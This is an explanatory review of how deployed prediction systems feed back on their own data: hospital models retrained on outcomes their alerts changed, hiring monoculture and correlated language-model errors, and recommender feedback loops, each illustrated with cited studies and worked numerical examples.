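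Users often received the best quality with an intermediate number of predictors, such as 16 in one of the posture experiments. Users have no choice when there is only one predictor, and each predictor has too little data when there are very many. The best number depends on the simulation's fixed total supply of data, whereas real companies can buy data or merge. Larger starting samples also weaken the effect.

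### A hospital model that cancels its own warning

Hospitals use models to prevent the outcomes the models predict, which complicates retraining. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign would die under ordinary care. A model predicts a 40% risk for them, above the hospital's alert threshold of 30%. Doctors respond to the alerts with extra treatment, and deaths fall to 20 per 100. When the hospital retrains the model on these new records, the predicted risk drops to 20%, so the alerts stop and deaths return to 40 per 100.

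The next retraining brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats. No stable model exists in this example, because any reported risk above 30% leads to 20% mortality and any below it leads to 40%. Over the years, an average of 30 patients in 100 die, compared with 20 if the hospital had never retrained. Training on all past years together doesn't help, because the estimate then hovers around 30%, the alerts run about half the time, and the average is still 30 deaths.

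The retrained model is accurate about the patients in its data, but the hospital mistakes a 20% death rate under urgent treatment for evidence that these patients don't need urgent treatment.

Training on the same records can also make a second model inaccurate. Suppose the first model warns of kidney injury, and its alerts prevent 20 of the 40 deaths that would otherwise occur among every 100 patients with the sign. A vendor then trains a second model to predict death, and it learns a risk of 20% for these patients. It passes a test on fresh records from the same hospital because the kidney alerts were still running when those records were made. If the hospital later switches the kidney model off, 40 in 100 of these patients die, but the second model still predicts 20%. If the second model's alerts also change the outcomes on which the hospital retrains the first, the two models form a hidden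 feedback loop.

### The simulation of 130,000 admissions

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022; revised version in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to estimate such effects. It is a simulation based on the records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. No doctor acted on the predictions, so the researchers altered the recorded outcomes to imitate what would have happened if doctors had.

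Two assumed rates determine how the simulation alters the data. The intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that lead doctors to change a patient's care. The effective intervention rate is the share that both change care and prevent the outcome. When a warning prevents the outcome, the simulation changes the record, for example from death to survival. Vaid and colleagues tried rates from 0 to 75%. They also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model marked as safe, rightly or wrongly, came to harm because staff became less vigilant. In the main results, they set each model's alert threshold to catch 90% of the patients who would have the outcome and measured specificity, the share of the other patients for whom the model correctly gives no alert.

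ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the losses from the published version:

| Scenario | What the simulation did | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Used a mortality model, then retrained it on the altered records | 9–39% of specificity after one retraining |
| Sequential deployment | Used a kidney-injury model, then trained a new mortality model | 8–15% of the mortality model's specificity |
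| Simultaneous use | Ran both models on the same patients | 1–28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The 39% comes from the Boston data, where specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The effective intervention rate was only 5%, and the drop seems large for so few changed outcomes. Part of it may come from the neglect assumption, because a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to lower its threshold when more patients who look safe die. Performance fell within one or two retrainings and then roughly levelled off.

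In the sequential scenario, 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data occurred within 72 hours after a kidney injury. The simulation reversed 18 of these deaths at a rate of 5% and 185 at a rate of 50%. Specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5% rate and to 0.54 at the 50% rate. The model's overall ability to rank patients by risk fell much less, by about 4% at most.

The result for simultaneous use depends heavily on how the simulation defined an invalid prediction. Whenever doctors acted on one model's prediction, the simulation counted the other model's prediction for that patient as invalid, because the patient's condition had changed. In practice, a drug that protects the kidneys may leave a forecast of death roughly correct, or a hospital could run the second model again on new measurements. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends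 collecting new data but notes that this can be costly or impractical.

### Self-fulfilling clinical predictions

A successful warning makes a model look wrong, but a model looks right when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case about ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. After being retrained on these outcomes, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital's records could not show this because none of these patients received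 it.

The model is performatively stable for these patients, and since it makes no errors about them, no other model could predict better. The harm therefore can't be detected by measuring accuracy, which may increase as the harm grows.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this occurs. In their main example, a cancer centre used to give palliative radiotherapy to everyone and now reserves it for patients whose slow-growing tumours promise longer survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

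Suppose, for illustration, that under the old policy 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survived six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The AUC, the usual measure of how well a model separates two groups, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more patients die within six months. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

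A related proof concerns calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. It shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. The hospital model that predicted a 40% risk of death was badly calibrated in its first year, when 20% died, because it led to treatment that prevented deaths. The proofs assume a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no patient feature and an old policy of treating everyone or no one, so they show that accuracy can mislead but not how often.

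*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* divides self-fulfilling prophecies into transformative ones, which change the outcome to the predicted one, and operative ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw life support because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient would have died anyway, the prophecy is operative. The patient loses less than with a transformative prophecy, but the hospital still can't tell from its records whether the prediction was right.

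### Evidence from hospitals in use

Recent trials suggest that many real models have too little effect to cause these loops. In a trial reported by Pharmacy Times (2026), a model's warning of kidney injury triggered an early consultation with a kidney specialist, but clinicians fully followed only 48% of the 306 recommendations. According to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*, 42% of patients with the early consultation developed a kidney injury, compared with 36% with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* describes a live pilot of a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Staff rarely acted on its warnings, partly because a high risk of death often doesn't point to any particular treatment.

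In Vaid and colleagues' terms, the kidney trial had an intervention rate near the upper part of their range and an effective intervention rate that may have been close to zero. If using a model prevents no outcomes, it doesn't distort the model's training data. But the trial had only 180 patients, too few to rule out an effective rate of 5%, and the simulation found large losses even at that rate. Neither study tested what happened to a model after retraining on the affected records.

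Hospitals often don't collect the information that such a test requires. *Prediction without intervention*, a review of models that predict missed appointments, found that only three of the studies it compared fed any results of interventions back to the model. A clinic may, for example, phone every patient with a high score without learning which calls made a difference.

### Recording, holding out and causal modelling

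Vaid and colleagues mainly recommend recording which patients a prediction affected. A developer can then delete those patients from the training data or add a marker for them. In the simulation, both methods restored some performance measures after retraining, but not the lost specificity. In the sequential scenario, they made no noticeable difference at high intervention rates.

The example of the 100 patients shows why. Suppose 50 of them look severely ill and have a 60% risk of death without treatment, while the other 50 have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 40 of the severe cases and 10 of the milder ones, and treatment halves the risk. Of the 50 untreated patients, 14 die. A developer who deletes the treated patients finds a risk of 28%, which is below the threshold, so the alerts stop anyway. Adding a marker isn't much better. Of the 50 treated patients, 13 die, so mortality is 26% with treatment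 and 28% without, and the treatment appears to make almost no difference even though it halves the risk.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving affected outcomes less weight instead of removing them. This keeps more of the data, but in the example it would only mix two misleading figures.

Causal modelling tries to correct for the doctors' choices. One method, inverse probability weighting, weights each untreated patient by one divided by the share of similar patients who went untreated. Only 10 of the 50 severe cases went untreated, so each counts five times, and their 6 deaths become 30. Among the 50 milder cases, 40 went untreated, so each counts 1.25 times, and their 8 deaths become 10. The total is 40 deaths in 100, which is the true risk without treatment. A model built this way can also estimate the risk with treatment, so the hospital can base its alerts on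 how much treatment would reduce a patient's risk. *AI as an intervention* recommends causal methods for any model meant to guide treatment.

The correction works only if the records contain what the doctors saw. If the doctors judged severity at the bedside without recording it, nobody can calculate the weights. The correction also fails if they treated every severe case, because there are no untreated severe cases to count. Balcarcel and colleagues add that these models need rich data, ideally from randomised trials, and may require too much computation to run in real time.

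A hospital can avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons by switching the alerts off for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a held-out group. It would need about 100 patients without alerts to tell with reasonable confidence that a 40% risk is above a 30% threshold, and in the example, 20 of them would die who could have lived. A hospital that knew this could not justify withholding the alerts. A held-out group is much easier to justify before anyone knows whether the alerts help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose a trial at that stage, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, get the model and others do not. The trial would compare the patients' outcomes instead of measuring the model's accuracy.

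Such trials are slow, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a model may be out of date before its trial ends. The effect of the alerts can also change as doctors come to trust or ignore them, so one early trial isn't enough to decide how to retrain the model years later. As an easier precaution, ACP Internist reports, Vaid and colleagues suggest simulating the planned updates at each hospital before installing the model there. Simulation puts no patients at risk, but the hospital has to guess how often its doctors will follow the alerts and how well the treatment will work.

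## Many decision-makers relying on similar models

Models at separate institutions can fail the same people because the models are alike, even if none of them changes anyone's outcome in the way the hospital models did. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

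In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. In a polyculture, decision-makers use different algorithms.

Suppose that qualified applicants each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of these applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same model in the same way, 30% are. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in both cases. The total number of wrongful rejections is also the same, at 90 per 100 qualified applicants. With independent errors, about 66 people receive at least one of those rejections, but with a shared model, 30 people receive three each. Those 30 people experience systemic failure, which means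 that every model that evaluates them makes an error.

Errors can also coincide without a shared model. Suppose three employers share no software, but each wrongly rejects 90% of qualified applicants with unusual careers and 15% of other qualified applicants. If one qualified applicant in five has an unusual career, each employer's overall error rate is 30%, and about 15% of qualified applicants are rejected by all three. We therefore can't tell from a high rate of systemic failure alone why the errors coincide.

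### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen everyone's hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. The farming analogy, by contrast, suggests that monoculture is dangerous only when something unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in a random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its own ranking. A firm can rely on its recruiters, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The result needs two conditions:

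- **Preference for the first position.** When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the next one on that list. A firm that hires after its rival then does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on the rival's list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** A firm that hires after its rival does better if the rival used a less accurate ranking, because the good candidates are more likely to be left.

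When a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm prefers its own recruiters if the algorithm is only slightly better than they are, and prefers the algorithm if it is much better. At some point in between, the firm does equally well with either. Because each firm prefers weaker competition, it does worse at that point than if both firms had kept their recruiters. If the algorithm is just slightly better than that, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

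Suppose, for illustration, that three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| The firm uses | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
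|---|---|---|
| Its recruiters | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 123.6 instead of 124.1. This Nash equilibrium is a coordination failure, but a very small one. It happens only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both adopt the algorithm, and above it, they both gain from doing so.

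The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also mostly small. One is about 4%, and in another example, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. But they note that cases can be constructed where hires become worth less than their wages. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of ranking errors. In the Plackett-Luce model, a standard alternative, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

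### Measuring systemic failure

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measures how often commercial systems fail on the same cases. In ecosystem-level analysis, researchers make a table with a row for each person and a column for each model, and mark every error. A row in which every model is wrong is a systemic failure. The researchers then compare the share of systemic failures with the share they would expect if the models erred independently.

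The data came from an earlier audit that ran nine commercial systems on eleven standard datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. Three systems recognised spoken commands, three read emotions from faces and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The suppliers were Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. Four of the datasets show the pattern:

| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
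|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FLUENT | Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| RAFDB | Facial emotion | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI | Sentiment of text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In all eleven datasets, the observed rate of systemic failure was higher than it would be if the systems erred independently. This rate cannot exceed the error rate of the most accurate system, and it was often about half that limit.

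Some systemic failure comes from cases that are hard for any model. In one dataset of faces, it was more common where human labellers disagreed about the emotion, but it also occurred where they all agreed. To explain the results by difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. They suspected that shared training data and components also contributed, but could not test this because the companies disclose so little about their systems.

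The audit also showed who benefits when a system improves. Whenever one system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year, Toups and colleagues checked whether the other two already got the corrected cases right. Cases that both other systems got wrong made up 27% of the errors that could have been corrected but only about 10% of those that were. When Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI texts, it corrected 78 systemic failures and created 78 new ones. One would expect roughly this pattern if engineers fix the easier errors first, so it does not show that the systems share a design. Still, people whom every system fails can't count on ordinary progress to help them.

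Toups and colleagues then compared models with human doctors, using 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had confirmed as malignant or benign. The errors of two dermatologists coincided even more than those of two models. However, the doctors' errors coincided to a similar degree on all skin tones, while the models' did not. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they were wrong together 1.5 points less often. Two doctors and two models are too few to say much about either in general, but the comparison shows that replacing software with people would not necessarily reduce systemic failure.

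### Correlated errors among large language models

Having hundreds of language models for employers to choose from may not protect applicants from monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if their errors had been random.

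Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One explanation is that good models rule out the obviously wrong answers, so their remaining errors are mostly the plausible ones. Some models may also be more closely related than their suppliers disclose. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An employer that buys from two vendors to get different models may therefore get two that are nearly the same.

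Two 2026 papers found that different language models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some confident errors, but the comparison covered only 46 questions, and some results were not statistically significant.

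Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, averaging many such models could remove only about a third of the variance in these differences. The true correlation may be lower, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

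In a simulation based on these ratings, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used a varied mix of language models, around 20% got none, far more than the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good screeners should agree to reject them, so 0.3% is not a sensible target.

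### Language models that write and screen applications

Applicants use language models too, which gives similar models a second way to affect hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each model then chose between the human summary and its own. After controlling for measurable differences in writing quality, they found that the larger models favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

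In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. Models showed a much weaker preference for their own summaries over another model's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and when human judges decided which summary was better, there was no clear self-preference between models. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using any good language model, rather than the employer's in particular.

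*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which everyone uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine models screened them. The screeners' rankings of candidates had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. Much of this agreement was probably correct, since half the candidates were strong matches for the job and half only moderate ones.

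The screeners also tended to agree about which model had written the best letter for the same candidate. The correlation between their judgements was 0.63 when they read only the letter and 0.27 when they also read the CV. They consistently marked down letters from two small models that an applicant could run on a laptop for free. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a disfavoured model and moderate candidates used a favoured one, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate. That effect is modest, but an applicant who used a disfavoured model would face it at many employers at once.

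Xu and colleagues suggest that such preferences could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring. If applicants switch to the style that screeners reward, and employers train later screeners on the people they hired, each round could strengthen the preference. None of these studies measured this feedback loop. There is some evidence, though, that applications become less informative as they become more alike. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of the job site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread AI writing led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

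### The case for shared models

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 proof, and Hedden now argue that critics have overstated the dangers of monoculture. Their main reply to the worry about exclusion is that the algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten remain jobless whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even if the firms share a ranking, a candidate whom one firm passes over may be the next firm's first choice, because the people ranked above her have already taken jobs.

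This reply is persuasive for hiring, where a firm usually lowers its standards until it fills a vacancy. It is weaker where nothing limits the number of people accepted. A bank can lend to everyone who scores above its threshold, and a voice assistant can understand one more speaker without losing the ability to understand another. There the arithmetic of the three employers applies directly, and a shared error leaves more people with nothing.

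Shared scoring can also benefit applicants. In Peng and Garg's model of matching markets, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, a candidate who gets one offer under monoculture gets offers from every firm and can take her favourite. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of 60 applicants and 30 single-vacancy firms, those who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of having time to apply everywhere. Applying to all 30 firms instead of one made a match about twice as likely under a single model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

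Employers tended to lose when they all used a single model, because it matched the best applicants less reliably. They did best when each used a recent, accurate model. This worked better than a random mix of models, even though the recent models' errors were more correlated.

Human judgement is less diverse than it may seem. Hedden and Raghavan point to research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A single algorithm gives auditors one place to look for discrimination, but it could also spread a severe bias to every employer. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group.

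Firms can also respond to one another. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that firms sharing an algorithm do much better if they account for competition for the same candidates instead of just following its ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan cite a related proof that total welfare is at least half of the best possible level when firms freely choose their ranking methods. That guarantee is not very comforting by itself, though they add that typical losses can be much smaller. None of these results addresses whether the same individuals lose every time.

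### Randomisation and diversity as remedies

The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified applicants, and each firm interviews a random 10% of the people the model rejects. With three firms, about 22 of the 30 still get no interview (30 × 0.9³). With 20 firms, about four get none. The firms have to draw separately, because if the vendor adds the randomness once and sends everyone the same score, the same people are rejected everywhere.

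The net loss of qualified candidates from interviewing random rejects depends on how many unqualified people apply. If the model also rejects 270 of 300 unqualified applicants and passes the other 30, a random 10% of all its rejects contains 3 qualified people and 27 unqualified ones. A firm with only 100 interview slots would have to drop 30 of the people the model chose. Dropping them at random would lose 21 qualified candidates to gain 3. A lottery among applicants just below the cutoff would probably make the net loss much smaller, but it wouldn't help someone like Behm if the model had placed him far down the list.

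In Kim and colleagues' simulation, using several models instead of one shared model helped a lot, but it mattered much less whether those models came from one company or many. Since better models make more similar errors, this benefit may shrink as models improve. Decision-makers would probably gain more diversity from using different information than from using different software. For example, a firm that sets a work test can notice a good candidate whom every résumé reader missed, and it has a commercial reason to set one if its rivals all read the same résumés.

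Voting can reduce the preference for AI-written text. Xu and colleagues combined the votes of each large model with those of two small models that had little self-preference, and the bias fell from 82 to 30 points for GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o to ignore authorship reduced it only to 61. Small models may be worse at evaluating résumés, so an employer would need to check that the method still selects good candidates.

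Hedden and Raghavan also simulated averaging many independent rankings into one that every firm uses. With 1,000 candidates, this shared ensemble produced better hires than separate rankings, and both did better than an ordinary shared ranking. The ensemble is a monoculture that uses the information of a polyculture, but someone would have to pay for all the separate rankings. The simulations also assumed that the rankings' errors were independent, and the language-model results suggest that real ensembles would gain less.

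Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to monoculture to be that it can hinder learning over time. If a good candidate makes a poor first impression, a shared platform may stop showing her to anyone and so never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each person taking whichever had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky start for the better option could make them all abandon it. When separate groups kept their own records, the combined evidence identified the better option more often.

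A shared algorithm could avoid this by deliberately giving a chance to candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that many platforms would do so consistently, because the first recruiter has to spend time on the interview and later recruiters get most of the benefit.

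## Recommender systems that learn from the people they influence

A hiring platform that stops showing a candidate also stops collecting evidence about her. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which products, songs or posts each user sees, have the same problem, because they learn what people like mainly from how people respond to earlier recommendations. They form a feedback loop with five steps:

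- The system scores the available items for a user and shows the ones with the highest scores.
- The user picks something, either from the recommendations or independently.
- The platform logs the choice, which is usually a purchase, a play or a click, since few people bother to leave ratings.
- Engineers retrain the model on the log.
- The retrained model scores the items again, and its scores now partly reflect what the previous model chose to show.

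Suppose listeners like two songs equally and play each song half the time they see it. By luck, song A gets 51 of the first 100 plays. If the system then shows each song in proportion to its plays, A gets 51% of the showings and, on average, 51% of the next plays. A's share of plays stays the same on average, so the loop gain is 1.

But recommenders usually favour the leader by more than that, because they fill their few places with the highest-scoring items. If the system shows each song in proportion to the square of its latest plays, A's share rises from 51% to 52%, 54%, 58%, 65%, 78% and 93% over six retrainings. At first, each retraining doubles A's lead over an even split, a gain of 2. The growth slows only when B has few plays left.

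Listeners' tastes haven't changed, but an analyst who sees only the plays would conclude that people prefer A by 13 to 1. Dividing plays by showings would reveal that A and B are equally appealing, but the platform must have logged the showings. Even then, B is now shown so rarely that any estimate of its appeal is noisy.

Better predictions don't necessarily stop a recommender from narrowing users' interests. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues in which a perfectly accurate recommender narrowed them quickly. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

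### Human-AI coevolution

In the song example, only the system changes. In practice, someone who hears A every day may come to like it, and then A will score higher even on plays divided by showings. Pedreschi and colleagues call this continuous mutual influence human-AI coevolution. It makes recommendation a case of performative prediction in which the predictions can change people's tastes as well as their choices.

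Librarians, friends and television have long influenced what people choose. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders differ from these influences in how many people they reach, how persuasive and fast they are, how complete a record they keep, and how many interactions they involve. A platform can steer millions of readers at once and then retrain its recommender on what they chose. Social networks run two of these feedback loops together, one for the posts users see and another for the accounts they follow.

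The available data usually show what users chose, but not what the system had recommended to them or when the platform retrained it. Researchers outside the companies therefore often rely on simulations.

### Simulated shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated the feedback loop using Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening records. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether recommenders broaden or narrow what people consume. Some had found a "diversity paradox", in which each person's consumption becomes more varied while the population as a whole concentrates on fewer items.

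The researchers trained eight recommenders on six months of real data and then ran the simulation for 24 months. Each simulated user picked as many items each day as the real user had. For each pick, the user either took one of 20 recommended items or chose independently from a list of generally popular items (40%), past favourites (40%) and items new to that user (20%). The probability of taking a recommendation, here called the adoption share, was 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%. The recommender retrained every month on the simulated choices.

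Barlacchi and colleagues' main measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every item gets the same number of picks, and it approaches 1 when nearly all picks go to one item out of many. A listener who plays two artists five times each has an individual Gini of 0, while one who plays one artist nine times and the other once has 0.4. The individual Gini covers only the items a person has consumed, so it measures how evenly they spread their picks, not how many different items they try. The collective Gini applies the same formula to each item's total picks across all users. They also measured how much users' sets of items overlapped.

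At the end of the 24 months, higher adoption had different effects on the two data sets:

| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Users and items | 1,021 shoppers, 1,448 items | 366 listeners, 9,254 artists |
| Individual diversity | Changed little, with a clear rise under some recommenders | Rose sharply under all eight |
| Collective concentration | Generally rose, at most from a Gini of 0.71 to 0.95 | Changed little |
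| Overlap between users | More than doubled under three recommenders | Rose by 15% at most |

The rise to 0.95 came from a recommender called SpectralCF. With it, coffee purchases were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. ItemKNN, an older method that suggests items similar to those a user already has, sent more purchases to mid-ranked and niche products. On Last.fm, listening could become more even without people exploring new music. With SpectralCF, they mostly redistributed their plays among music they already knew.

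These results compare adoption shares at the end of the simulation. When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each adoption share from month to month, individual diversity fell steadily under every recommender and on both data sets. In a hypothetical example, the individual Gini starts at 0.30 with low adoption and 0.20 with high adoption, and rises by 0.15 in both cases. Users with high adoption end at 0.35, so they are more diverse than users with low adoption, who end at 0.45, but less diverse than when they began. Collective concentration also rose over time, but more and more slowly, so this loop seems to level off.

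Barlacchi and colleagues' conclusion that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory seems too strong. They report the decline at every adoption share, and the shares they simulated include zero. If diversity also falls when nobody follows a recommendation, something other than the recommender must be at least partly responsible. The rule for independent choices may contribute, because it favours popular items and past favourites and so forms its own feedback loop. The measure may also contribute, because someone who has bought three different things once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which can only rise with repeat purchases.

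The difference between adoption shares on the same date is probably a better estimate of the recommender's effect. By that comparison, recommendations spread individual listening more evenly on Last.fm and concentrated collective demand on Amazon.

### Simulated visits to restaurants and bars

In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) used a similar design to study where people go in a city. Their data were 166,306 check-ins on the app Foursquare by 1,083 New Yorkers at 23,459 venues in 2012 and 2013. They trained seven recommenders on the first 210 days and simulated the remaining 94 days, retraining the recommenders every week. The type of venue came from the real data, so if a person went to a restaurant one evening, the simulation chose only which restaurant the simulated person visited.

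People who choose for themselves either return to a familiar venue or explore a new one. The probability of exploring is 0.6 × *S*^(−0.21), where *S* is the number of venues a person has already visited. Someone who has visited 10 venues explores 37% of the time, and someone who has visited 100 explores 23%.

All the recommenders made individuals' visits more even. With MultiVAE, a neural network, the average individual Gini fell from about 0.2 at zero adoption to 0.09 at full adoption. But the collective Gini rose from about 0.48 to 0.70, so the city's visits became much more concentrated. Two other recommenders also raised the collective Gini sharply, while ItemKNN lowered it slightly, to about 0.44.

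People can each visit a wider variety of places while their visits as a group become more concentrated, because they add the same places to their routines. Imagine 100 people who each eat only at a different local restaurant. An app persuades all of them to divide their meals among the same ten popular restaurants. Each person now visits ten restaurants instead of one, but 90 restaurants may have lost all their customers.

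Mauro and colleagues found signs of this in the simulated visits. In the real data, the most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of all person-venue pairs. With full adoption of MultiVAE, it accounted for 57% of the pairs in which the person was new to the venue. These figures aren't fully comparable, since people may favour popular places on a first visit even without an app. People also visited the same venue in the same period as others more often. Among the 15 people with the most such overlaps, the share of possible pairs who overlapped rose from 11% to 90%.

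A simulation of Tokyo gave similar results. Mauro and colleagues describe their work as a "what-if analysis", because they had no data on real recommendations or on how people responded to them. Their simulated people are all equally likely to follow a recommendation, and crowding doesn't make a venue less attractive to them. Real queues would probably weaken the concentration by deterring some people from popular venues.

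### People who learn from biased systems

Besides changing what people choose, algorithms can change how people judge what they see. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, so an unbiased judge would answer "more sad" 50% of the time.

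| Who judged the faces | Share of "more sad" answers |
|---|---|
| 50 people | 53.1% |
| A neural network trained on those people's answers | 65.3% |
| 50 new people, before they saw any of the network's answers | 49.9% |
| The same new people, while working with the network | 56.3% on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks |

The new participants answered each set before they saw the network's answer, so the rise shows a change in their own judgement and not just copying.

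The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If the answers were pure noise but 53% of them were "more sad", the best strategy would be to predict "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such answers, and it did that. When they instead trained it on correct answers with the same 3-point bias added, its bias was also 3 points.

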